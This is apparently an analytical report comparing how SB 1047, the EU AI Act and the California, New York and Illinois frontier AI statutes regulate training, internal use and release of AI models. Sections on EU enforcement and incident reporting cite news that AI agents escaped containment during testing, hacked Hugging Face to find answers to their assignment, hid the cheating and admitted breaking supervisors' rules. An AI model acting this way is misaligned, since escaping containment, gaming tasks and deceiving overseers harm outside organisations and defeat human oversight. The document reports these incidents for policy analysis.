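SB 1047's enforcement was weaker than it might appear from the list of duties. The main fine for a first violation was up to 10% of the model's training compute cost (up to $10 million for a $100 million run). But it applied only if the violation caused harm or theft or posed an imminent threat to public safety. If a company started training without a protocol and none of these followed, the attorney general could apparently still seek a court order against it. The bill also required annual outside audits from 2026 and protected employees who reported violations.

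### Would building the next model have counted as use?

Suppose a company has finished training a model, A, and wants to use it to write code and run experiments for its successor, B. Nobody outside the company has access to either model. SB 1047 would have required a risk assessment first unless this use was for a purpose "exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation of the covered model" or to complying with the law.

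"The covered model" most naturally means the model in use, which is A. Helping to build B does not train or evaluate A, so the exemption would not apply. Another part of the bill supports this reading. The safety protocol had to address the possibility that somebody could use a model to "create another covered model" in a dangerous way, so the drafters had a phrase for a successor and did not use it in the exemption. That passage also shows that they saw building new models as a possible source of risk. The bill told courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes.

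A company could have argued that B would also be a covered model, so work on B was related to training "the covered model". This reading is possible but strained, because it would have exempted most of an AI company's research, however capable the model doing the work, and the word "exclusively" suggests that the drafters wanted a narrow exception.

The exemption is harder to apply when a model helps to improve itself. If A generates practice problems for its own further training, that looks like training A, and the exemption would probably apply. But under the bill, fine-tuning produced a new model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Below that level, the result was generally a "derivative" of A. A company could therefore have argued that a long series of smaller upgrades was continued training of one model, even if the last version was far more capable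 than the first.

On balance, using a finished model (A) to build a separate successor (B) would have counted as regulated use, though no court ever had to decide. The company could still have done the work, but it would have had to assess A, keep its test records and add suitable safeguards, and it could not have used A if the risk was unreasonable. A drawback of the wording was that some safety work would have needed the same assessment, because using A to look for dangerous behaviour in B is evaluation of B. The delay would have been small for any company that had already assessed A for other purposes.

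The bill set no minimum amount of use, so one engineer giving the model an ordinary programming task would have triggered the duties. This avoids having to decide when use has become extensive. But employees might have started working with a snapshot from partway through training, before it had reached 10^26 operations, and the developer could have argued that it was not yet a covered model.

Other parts of the bill fitted unreleased models badly. The bill required developers to keep their protocols and test results for as long as a model was available for commercial or public use, plus five years. If a company never offered the model to anyone, it is unclear when that period would have started or ended. The annual compliance statement was required only while a model was in, or available for, "commercial or public use", and a company's private use of a model for its own business may or may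 not count as commercial use. The legislature evidently meant to cover internal use, but wrote some of the supporting rules with released models in mind.

### The earlier version: a safety judgment before training

The version that came before the state senate's judiciary committee in April 2024 put much more weight on the start of training. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a developer had to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably rule out the model having a hazardous capability or coming close to one. The developer had to allow a margin for safety and consider what others might add to the model later. It then had to certify its determination to a new state office under penalty of perjury.

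A developer that could make the determination was exempt from most of the other duties. Other developers had to prepare security measures, a shutdown capability and a protocol, much as in the final bill, and could not train the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. After training, they had to test the model and reassess whether they could make the determination.

A developer could base the first determination only on earlier models. That might be enough for a model clearly weaker than one others had already tested, but the most capable model of its time would have no such comparison. An honest developer at the frontier could therefore seldom have ruled out a hazardous capability in advance, and would usually have had to meet the full set of duties. The committee's version excused a good-faith mistake if the developer reported it within 30 days of completing training and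 stopped operating the model until it complied.

By August the legislature had dropped the determination and moved the explicit ban from the start of training to the first use or release. This made the bill more lenient about starting a training run, but the legislature also tightened the rules on private use after training. The spring version's post-training rules applied before "commercial, public, or widespread use", which might not have included a small research team working with the model every day. The final bill covered any use beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance.

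### The veto and the sponsors' reply

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and size, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that it did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. In his view, it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

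Newsom objected to SB 1047's threshold and did not argue that the start of training was too early. He agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe and that developers must adopt safety protocols, and a year later he signed SB 53, a different bill on frontier models. His objection still affects when duties would begin, because a developer usually doesn't know before training where people will use a general-purpose model. A law that depends on the setting of use will therefore tend to start later, when somebody puts the model to work.

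His criticism of size has some force, because the final bill would not have covered a cheap but dangerous model. The spring version would have covered slightly more, since it included models that performed similarly to the largest ones. His argument about setting is less convincing for the harms that SB 1047 addressed, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon can ask an ordinary chatbot, not just one used in a hospital or power station. The bill also took some account of actual risk. It required the preparations for every covered model, but banned use and release only if the particular model posed an unreasonable risk.

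Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, and its sponsors replied the same day in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a statement from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Wiener called it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill lacked an empirical basis, and complained that Newsom had not raised his criticisms while the bill could still be amended. He also argued that the veto left the largest developers with only voluntary commitments, which nobody could enforce. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund added that catastrophic threats might appear quickly, so waiting was a gamble with public safety. Wiener and Calvin gave reasons to adopt binding rules soon, but did not answer Newsom's point that the setting in which a model is used should matter. Neither side discussed whether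 a developer's own use of an unreleased model was risky enough to need a law.

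## Does the EU AI Act reach a model used only inside its developer?

The EU AI Act, unlike Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047, is in force. But the legislature wrote no rule specifically for internal use, so whether the Act covers a model that never leaves its developer depends on a few definitions, one paragraph of the preamble and some non-binding guidelines. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question, and it does not appear to have done so. On the best reading, the Act covers some internal use, mainly where a company's products depend on the model or where its use affects people's rights. A developer could still try to stay outside the Act in several ways.

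### Models, systems and a gap between them

The Act treats AI models and AI systems separately. A model is the trained network, while a system combines one or more models with other components, such as an interface, software tools and hardware. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on a GPT model.

Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to companies, wherever they are based, that place an AI system on the EU market or put one into service in the EU, and to companies that place a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. "Placing on the market" and "putting into service" mean roughly what they do in other EU product law, and Article 3(11) expressly defines putting into service to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". The Act has no equivalent provision for models. This difference is easier to see in SpringLex's *Article 2 Scope* (2024), an online copy of the Act that inserts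 the definitions of both terms into the article itself.

The gap matters because the duties aimed at frontier AI apply to models. The strictest cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the usual US threshold. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model if it is as capable as the most advanced ones. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. The duties for systems mostly concern particular uses, such as screening job applicants, and would hardly affect a coding assistant that a company built for its own engineers. Even if the Act covers the assistant, the company would therefore have few duties unless the Act also covers the model inside.

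Article 3(63) is a further obstacle because its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. On a quick reading, the Act doesn't cover a model until its release.

### The argument for coverage

Pistillo argues that this quick reading is wrong, because a model is almost never used on its own. To write code or run experiments, it needs an interface for staff to instruct it, access to the company's files, and permission to use tools and computers. Once engineers add these, they have built an AI system. One example is AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built around its Gemini models. Google has used it to improve its data centres, its chip designs and the training of the Gemini models it runs on.

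The company then makes the system available to its staff. If some of them are in the EU, the company has supplied the system for its own use in the Union and so has put it into service. The words "for own use" would have no effect if a company could not supply a system to itself.

Recital 97 extends the argument from the system to the model. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law, in which the legislature explains its reasons. Under Recital 97, when a company builds its own general-purpose model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". The duties for models then apply in addition to any duties for the system. A company could therefore place a model on the market, in the legal sense, without offering it to anyone.

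*Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, contains an earlier version of this analysis. Under that version, a model counted as placed on the market once a company had integrated it into a system. Pistillo's 2026 version adds that the company must also put the system into service. This fits the recital better, because engineers can integrate a model into a prototype that nobody uses.

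The argument's main weakness is that it relies on a recital. The Court of Justice uses recitals to interpret the articles of a law, but it does not let a recital override them. Article 3(9) refers to making a model available "on the Union market", and a company's own engineers are not a market in the ordinary sense. The argument would work if the court decided that Recital 97 merely clarifies this definition, but it would probably fail if the court decided that the recital extends it. The *Blue Guide*'s default rule for goods made for own use also points against coverage, and a recital is an odd place for an exception to that rule.

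The argument is also partly circular. Recital 97 concerns a company that integrates a "general-purpose AI model", but a model used for research doesn't meet that definition until the company places it on the market. A developer whose unreleased model only helps to train the next one could argue that it has no general-purpose AI model yet, so the recital cannot apply. One reply is that the research exclusion is meant for work on a prototype and ends when the company starts using the finished system. Recital 97 also limits the exclusion to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping, so a model that also drafts contracts would not qualify. But the word "sole" is missing from the article, and the developer could argue that articles take precedence over recitals.

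Pistillo also considers a broader reading of "placing on the market" that would include making a model available for use in the company's own business. Other EU laws provide some support for this reading. The regulation on products linked to deforestation, for instance, defines commercial activity to include use in a trader's own business. But "placing on the market" and "putting into service" would then mean almost the same thing, and the legislature would have had little reason to use both terms. Pistillo acknowledges this problem and finds the argument based on Recital 97 more persuasive.

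Pistillo also argues that excluding internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them would have an odd result. The Act would cover an internal system built on a narrow and fairly weak model, but not one built on the company's most capable model. This is a good reason to keep the systems within the Act. It is less clear that the model duties must also apply, since the legislature may have chosen lighter rules for models. Pistillo notes that the commentators Patrick Van Eecke and Bartholomäus Regenhardt describe the model duties this way.

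### When is a process "purely internal"?

Recital 97 also contains an exception. The model duties "in any case" do not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided that these are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and that the use does not affect the rights of natural persons (human beings, not companies). Pistillo quotes this sentence in a footnote, but it deserves more weight. The words "in any case" suggest that the exception applies even when a company has built the model into a working system. Integration and internal use are therefore not always enough to trigger the model duties.

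Still, the exception is narrow, because a company must meet both conditions. A model that ranks job applicants would not qualify, because it affects their rights. A model that runs part of a service that customers pay for is probably essential to that service, so it would probably not qualify either. A model that only summarises the minutes of routine meetings would probably be exempt.

Using a model to build its successor is harder to classify. "Essential" could mean that the company could not provide its product without the process. The company could then argue that its engineers would have built the new model anyway, only more slowly, though that argument gets weaker as AI does more of the work. The word could also mean that the process is a central part of making the product, in which case developing the next model is clearly essential for a company that sells access to models. This second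 meaning fits the recital better, because the legislature evidently wanted to exempt uses that do not reach outsiders even indirectly. But if the company planned to keep the successor to itself too, or used both models only to trade its own money on financial markets, it would be hard to name any product or service for third parties.

The Commission takes much the same approach. Pistillo cites its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models as listing a model "used for internal processes" among the examples of placing on the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* summarizes the guidelines with a qualification: the processes must be essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or affect the rights of natural persons in the EU. The guidelines therefore follow the recital's exception and do not cover all internal use. They are not legally binding, but the Commission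 will base its enforcement on them, so a company that prefers a narrower reading should expect to defend it in court.

In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, Andrš (2026) warns that companies cannot assume the Act excludes what stays in-house. The article followed OpenAI's disclosure that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role. That same month, July 2026, the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which was meant to simplify its implementation. Andrš links to the amended text and still treats the coverage of internal models as a question that needs an answer.

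### The exceptions for research and testing

Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models that a company builds and puts into use "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". An AI company might argue that everything its research staff do with an unreleased model is scientific research.

This argument is weak for most frontier models. Companies usually train these models to do many things, and few companies would use them only for science. Recital 25 also confirms that other AI systems remain subject to the Act even if people use them for research, and treats "product-oriented" research separately from scientific research. Pistillo therefore concludes that the exemption covers only models built and used for scientific work that isn't aimed at a product.

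The Act does not define scientific or product-oriented research, so Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which distinguishes them by scale and purpose. On this approach, scientific research would include "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw, such as a hidden objective, so they can study it under controlled conditions. It would also include a small model that OpenAI trained with most of its weights forced to zero to make its internal workings easier to understand. Research on using chips more efficiently, or on fixing weaknesses in a current product through further training, would be product-oriented.

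The comparison has limits, as Pistillo accepts. Scientific projects can be very large, as the Large Hadron Collider shows, and the EU's data protection law describes scientific research broadly, including technological development and privately funded work. Purpose is also hard to determine. If an internal model produces a better way to train neural networks, the company may publish the discovery as science and use it in its next product.

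Pistillo also raises a possible loophole. Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", so the exemption might apply even if only one of the two is purely scientific. A company could then build a research-only agent around a general-purpose model and claim the exemption for the agent, or perhaps even for the model. This is an open question, but the company would at least have to keep the agent away from product work, which will seldom be possible for long if the company sells AI and the agent does AI research.

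Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity on a system or model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. This clearly covers early experiments, and probably most pre-training and post-training. The exemption does not extend to work that the model itself does. If a company uses a finished model (A) to help build its successor (B), the work on B may be exempt development, but the company still has its duties for A if A is already in service. Recital 25 supports this reading by confirming that the exemption does not remove the duty to comply once a company puts the resulting system into service.

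It is hard to tell when testing has ended. Companies let employees use early snapshots partly to find faults, so an engineer who uses one for ordinary programming is both doing useful work and testing the model. If any continued testing were enough for the exemption, a company could keep a model in "testing" for years. It would be better for the exemption to depend on whether staff rely on the model for work they would have to do anyway. Article 2(8), as adopted in 2024, also excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption, which makes it harder to describe ordinary use as a test.

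### Does the use have to be in the EU?

The easiest way for a developer to avoid the Act may be to keep its internal use outside the EU. Putting a system into service for one's own use counts only if that use is "in the Union", and Pistillo notes that it's unclear how authorities will interpret this. The clearest example of use in the Union is a company giving the system to staff in its EU offices. A US company could avoid that by blocking access from those offices and running the model only in California. Google DeepMind's headquarters, in London, are also outside the EU.

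Two other parts of Article 2 reach further, but they apply only to AI systems, not models. Article 2(1)(b) covers users of AI systems who are based or located in the EU. Article 2(1)(c) covers providers and users elsewhere if people in the EU use the system's output. Pistillo gives the example of a company that runs an internal research system abroad and sends the results to its European staff to use in their work. The Act might then cover the system, but if the company never put it into service in the EU, Recital 97 would give no clear reason to treat the model as placed on the EU market. The duties for frontier models might therefore still not apply.

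The Commission could try to close this gap through its guidelines. If a company uses a model in California to run a service that it sells in Europe, the Commission could argue that the internal process is essential to a product on the EU market. This would be reasonable where the product depends directly on the model's daily operation. It would be harder to justify treating model A as available on the EU market because it helped to write the training code for model B months earlier. Nobody in the EU would have used A or anything that A produced directly.

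### The duty to give notice during training

One duty in the Act can apply before a model is finished. A provider must inform the Commission "without delay", and within two weeks, once its general-purpose model meets the 10^25 FLOP threshold or it becomes known that the model will. Developers plan their computing power in advance, so the two weeks should usually begin before training or early in it.

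The notice rules do not require a developer to delay training. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would pass 10^25 operations in about 28 hours and could reach 1.2 × 10^26 in two weeks. A company that approved a large run shortly before starting it could finish before the two-week deadline, though it might struggle to show that it had given notice "without delay".

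A provider may argue in the notice that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. According to the Commission's FAQ, if the Commission accepts the argument, the provider is free of the systemic-risk duties once it learns of the decision. If the Commission rejects it, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, which could be during pre-training.

A provider can have duties during development even though Article 2(8) exempts development, most plausibly because these duties apply to a model being developed for the market. Without them, the provider would have no reason to notify the Commission that a model *will* meet the threshold.

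But that explanation is hard to apply to a developer that plans no release. The duty to notify falls on a "provider", which the Commission describes as a company that develops a model and places it on the market. Taken literally, this would mean that no company is a provider until release, and early notice would be impossible. The term must therefore include a company that intends to place its model on the market, but it is much harder to include a company that has no such intention. The FAQ supports this reading by describing providers' duty to notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, about models "to be placed on the EU market". Elsewhere it refers more loosely to notice "when developing a model with systemic risk", but that passage also describes the duties of providers.

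The answer thus depends on how the developer plans to use the model internally. If it plans a use that counts as placing on the market under Recital 97, it should notify the Commission even though no customer will ever get access. If it plans to use the model only for research outside the EU, it probably doesn't have to. A company that later changed its plans would have to notify the Commission promptly, but the Commission would not have been notified during training, and the company's original intent would be difficult to prove. Executive Order 14110 avoided this problem by requiring companies to report large training runs whether or not they planned a release.

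### The Code of Practice

A provider can show that it complies with the model duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 2025 or by another adequate means. Pistillo quotes several passages about the period before release from the code's safety and security chapter. Signatories must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development. They may continue to develop, use or supply a model only if they have found its systemic risks acceptable.

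As written, this is stricter than the final version of SB 1047, which did not explicitly ban further training of a dangerous model. But the company is the first to judge whether the risk is acceptable.

The code's glossary defines use of a model to include use by the signatory, and its list of sources of systemic risk includes the ability to automate AI research. Recital 110 of the Act also mentions risks from models training other models. These passages show that the EU regards internal use as a possible source of danger. They do not settle whether the Act applies to a model used only internally, because the code is a way of complying with the Act and cannot extend it.

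The AI Office gets its most detailed information from Model Reports. In each report, a signatory must describe how it has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It must also outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems. But the code ties these reports to placing a model on the market, so a company need not prepare one each time its employees get access to a new model.

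For a model that eventually reaches customers, the Commission may therefore receive the full account only after a period of internal use. Pistillo writes that METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in May 2026 that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. If a model never reaches customers, there may be no report on it. The AI Office might still hear of it indirectly, because a report on a released model has to outline plans to develop that released model further with other AI models. But the outline would be brief and would not include the internal model's test results.

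### What has the Commission done so far?

The model duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (JURIST, 2026) adds that officials can request technical records and question company staff, and that the Commission has opened confidential channels for reporting violations. These channels could matter more for internal models than for released ones, since employees may be the only people who know an internal model exists.

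The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties to evaluate, secure and report on those models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but she did not name the companies.

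In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of the information requests. The two companies received them after their AI agents hacked outside organisations during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing the Euronews report, says the AI Office had found that the documents the companies provided voluntarily were insufficient. A request for information is not a finding that a company broke the law, and the Euronews report mentions no such finding.

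An unnamed Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes from its testing environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, disagreed. He said the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as put into service.

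Scannell's argument fits the wording better. Placing on the market and putting into service both involve supply, and a company whose agent breaks out of a test has not supplied it to anybody. The sentence in Article 2(8) about real-world testing doesn't clearly help the Commission, because the test was supposed to stay in a closed environment. According to Euronews, the Commission compares these incidents to a virus escaping from a laboratory. But the EU's contained-use rules for microbes apply before anything escapes, and there is no such law for AI models.

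The Commission may have a stronger case if it relies on what the company was doing with the model before the escape. If staff in the EU were already using it for product work, or if the agent ran on a model already on the market, the Commission would not need to treat the escape as supply. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that the EU considers its existing powers sufficient, while legal experts question how far they extend. The official's position would in any case cover only models that cause trouble outside the company, so it would not require a developer to assess an internal model before anything went wrong.

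The Commission's strongest powers also suit released models better. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Withdrawing or recalling a model would achieve nothing if the developer had never supplied it to anyone. For an internal model, the Commission would have to rely on its other powers, such as demanding that the company reduce the risks and fining it for breaking the rules.

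## How do US laws and bills since 2025 treat training, internal use and release?

Three US states have frontier AI statutes that include duties about a developer's internal use of its models. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the first, has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three as sharing one regulatory template.

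The template relies on disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it manages "catastrophic risk", and must then follow it. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model might do this by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human supervision, or by evading control. The definition includes risks from developing, storing and using a model as well as from releasing it. But the three statutes forbid a developer to use or release a dangerous model only if the developer's own framework does, whereas SB 1047 would have forbidden it directly.

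### Is starting a training run enough to be covered?

California's SB 53 covers a company from the start of a sufficiently large training run, even before the run passes the statute's computing threshold. It defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", according to the copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the definition includes a person who has started training and "intends to use" that much computing power. SB 53 does not cover a company that has only planned its first such run and reserved the chips, whereas Executive Order 14110 would have required such a company to report.

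New York uses the same definition in S. 8828, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January and which replaced the RAISE Act's original text. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" such a model, but leaves out the words about intention. A company could argue that the Illinois act doesn't cover it until its training run has passed 10^26 operations. A court would probably reject that argument because it would make the word "initiates" almost redundant.

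All three statutes also count compute from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification together with the original training run, a point the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule left open in 2024. A model may therefore reach the compute threshold only near the end of development.

The state laws have a development-stage trigger only in a limited sense, because the start of training mainly determines which companies are covered. Starting a first large run makes a company a frontier developer, and in California and New York it then remains one because it "has trained" a frontier model. Starting a later run triggers no new duty, so the company doesn't have to notify the state, write a plan for the new model or assess it before training. SB 1047, by contrast, would have required safeguards and a protocol before the initial training of each covered model.

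Most of the duties also depend on the company's revenue. Only a "large" frontier developer, with more than $500 million in annual revenue counting its affiliates, has to publish a framework or report regularly on internal use. The threshold is a reasonable way to spare small firms, but it suits internal use poorly because a company that keeps its models to itself may have little revenue. A start-up with no revenue could raise several billion dollars from investors, train a frontier model and use it only for research without becoming a large frontier developer in any of the three states. It would still have to report serious incidents, but the main penalty clauses in New York and Illinois apply only to large developers.

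### The duties, sorted by trigger

The table groups the main duties by the event that triggers them. All frontier developers must report incidents and produce the basic transparency report, while the other duties apply only to large frontier developers.

| Trigger | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becoming a large frontier developer | Publish and follow a safety framework | Publish and follow a safety framework; file a disclosure statement with the state | File a disclosure statement from 2027; publish and follow a framework from 2028; hire an outside auditor every year from 2028 |
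| Starting a later training run | No new duty | No new duty if the disclosure statement is current | No new duty if the disclosure statement is current |
| Deciding to use a model extensively inside the company | Review risk assessments and safeguards, as the framework describes | As in California | As in California, from 2028 |
| The calendar | Send the state a confidential summary of internal-use risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses; review the framework yearly | As in California, but the state must agree to a different schedule | As in New York; the yearly framework review follows once the framework is due |
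| A critical safety incident | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Report within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | As in New York |
| Release to a third party | Publish a transparency report before or at the same time | As in California | As in California, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |

The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer, *California's SB 53*, contrasts the act with SB 1047, describing it as focused on "deployment-stage obligations". That fairly describes the transparency report, the part the public mostly sees, but the other duties in the table can apply to a company that has never released a frontier model. The bigger change from SB 1047 is that most of the duties now apply to the company and its routines, and only the transparency report is firmly tied to each new model.

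The disclosure statement requirement comes closest to a condition on training. In New York, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. Illinois has almost the same rule. A newcomer with enough revenue becomes a large frontier developer when it starts training a frontier model, so it must file beforehand to avoid breaking the rule on its first day.

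The statement is much less demanding than a licence. It identifies the company, its addresses, its main owners and some people to contact, and need not mention any particular model. The penalty for not filing one is $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a company of this size. As Kwon and Casper point out, the state learns from registration who the developers are but not what systems they have internally. California doesn't require developers to register.

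New York's act also applies only to frontier models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. If a company trains a model in Texas and only its staff in California use it, the act would not apply until the company offered the model to customers in New York. The EU's requirement that internal use take place "in the Union" creates much the same problem.

### What the word "extensively" decides

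The review before internal use is potentially the most valuable of these duties, but the drafting is weak. The statutes require the framework to cover how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a frontier model "or use it extensively internally". The developer must comply with its framework or risk a fine, but the statutes do not directly order it to review a model before its staff use it. The content and timing of the review therefore depend largely on what the developer has written in its framework.

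None of the statutes defines "extensively". Suppose 20 researchers run 10,000 copies of an unreleased model day and night to design experiments for its successor, while 5,000 employees of the same company use another unreleased model to edit their emails. The first case is clearly more worrying, but if extensive use means use by many people, only the second model needs the review. If it means a large amount of work or computing power, the first model needs the review too.

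Companies can choose between such readings when they write their frameworks. One company could promise a review when half its staff have access to the model, and another when the model gets permission to change the company's code. California would have some difficulty objecting to either, because SB 53 only requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" the matter. New York's law is slightly stricter and requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" it.

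The statutes also assume that the company decides to use the model extensively, a difficulty that a definition might not fix. In Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4.6, use of early versions spread gradually during late training, with no obvious decision of that kind. If a few engineers try a snapshot in March and most of the company relies on it by May, an investigator would have to use the company's own access logs to show when the use became extensive and whether the review came first.

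New York could clarify "extensively" without new legislation, because the office that administers the act can make rules to implement it. California's statute requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates each year to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not to the meaning of "extensively".

This weakness is limited because the word appears in only one of the provisions on internal use. The framework must also cover how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use in general, including the risk of a model circumventing oversight. The periodic summaries cover any amount of internal use. A company therefore can't avoid these duties by keeping its internal use small. But it may be able to postpone the review until the model has been in use for some time, when the harm the review was meant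 to prevent could already have happened.

### Reports on a schedule

The states get regular information about internal use only through the summaries that large developers must send every three months. Each summary covers "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from the developer's internal use of frontier models. In California the summary goes to the Office of Emergency Services, in New York to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and in Illinois to the state's emergency management agency.

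A developer that has done no assessments might argue that the word "any" leaves it with nothing to send. That defence would be weak in California, where the developer must describe in its framework how it assesses internal-use risk, and must follow that framework. It would be stronger in Illinois during 2027, when the summaries are already due but the framework is not. This difference will probably matter little in practice, since a large developer that is also subject to California's law will have a framework anyway.

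A calendar trigger has the advantage that nobody has to decide when internal use began, but it delays reporting. Suppose summaries are due at the end of March and the end of June. If staff start using a new model on 5 April and the company releases it on 10 June, the state may first read about the internal use almost three weeks after the release. This could be common, since METR estimates that the best internal models were about two months ahead of public ones. The statutes provide for written updates "as appropriate", which seems to let the developer decide whether a new model warrants one. Kwon and Casper also note that California and New York get summaries without the underlying test data and cannot independently verify them.

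California's law is also weaker because it lets a developer replace the three-month schedule with any other reasonable one by telling the state in writing, while New York and Illinois require the agency's agreement.

Illinois is also the only one of the three to require independent audits. From 2028, an auditor must check each year whether a large developer has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks, summaries and transparency reports. The auditor gets unredacted documents, including anything the company has written about internal use. The audit will test whether the company kept its promises without judging whether they were adequate.

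### Reports after an incident

California, New York and Illinois require developers to report critical safety incidents whether or not the model has been released, and each state's reporting system must record whether an incident was associated with internal use. California allows 15 days from discovery. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened, so a company can't delay the deadline by prolonging its investigation.

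These deadlines apply to a narrow set of incidents. Unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts. The only kind of incident that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

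If a thief copied the weights of an unreleased model, the developer would therefore have no duty under these provisions to report the theft until someone was hurt. This is strange, because the same statutes require frameworks to explain how developers protect unreleased weights. SB 1047 would have required a report once the theft increased the risk of critical harm.

The 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how hard the rule on deception can be to apply. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. They also tried to hide their cheating, and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules. The attack apparently injured nobody, so deception is the most plausible ground for a report. The statutes exempt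 deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI could invoke that exemption, though a test of hacking skill is not obviously designed to elicit deception. If the exemption did not apply, somebody would still have to decide whether the episode showed a materially increased risk of a disaster as large as the statutes specify. The wording seems to favour reporting, though a company's lawyers could reasonably disagree.

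### Release to a third party

All three statutes define "deploy" as making a model "available to a third party" to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. An employee is not a third party in the ordinary sense, so internal use alone doesn't trigger the transparency report. The definition excludes access whose primary purpose is developing or evaluating the model, and Illinois also excludes access primarily for research. A developer can therefore give outside evaluators a model without having to publish the report.

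A limited release counts, such as the one that gave selected organisations Mythos Preview for their own cybersecurity work. A developer can meet the duty by including the required information in a system card.

Corporate groups are a harder case because the statutes don't define "third party" and use "affiliate" only when counting revenue. If Google DeepMind lets the rest of Google use a new model, the natural reading is that DeepMind hasn't deployed it, because both belong to the same group. On that reading, a large conglomerate could use a model across many different businesses without owing a transparency report.

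Smaller developers have to include fairly little in the report, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the part that outside evaluators played. There is no waiting period or approval, so developers can publish the report when they release the model. The duty also applies to a "substantially modified" version, but the developer sets out in its own framework how it decides when a change is substantial.

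### What has happened under SB 53 so far?

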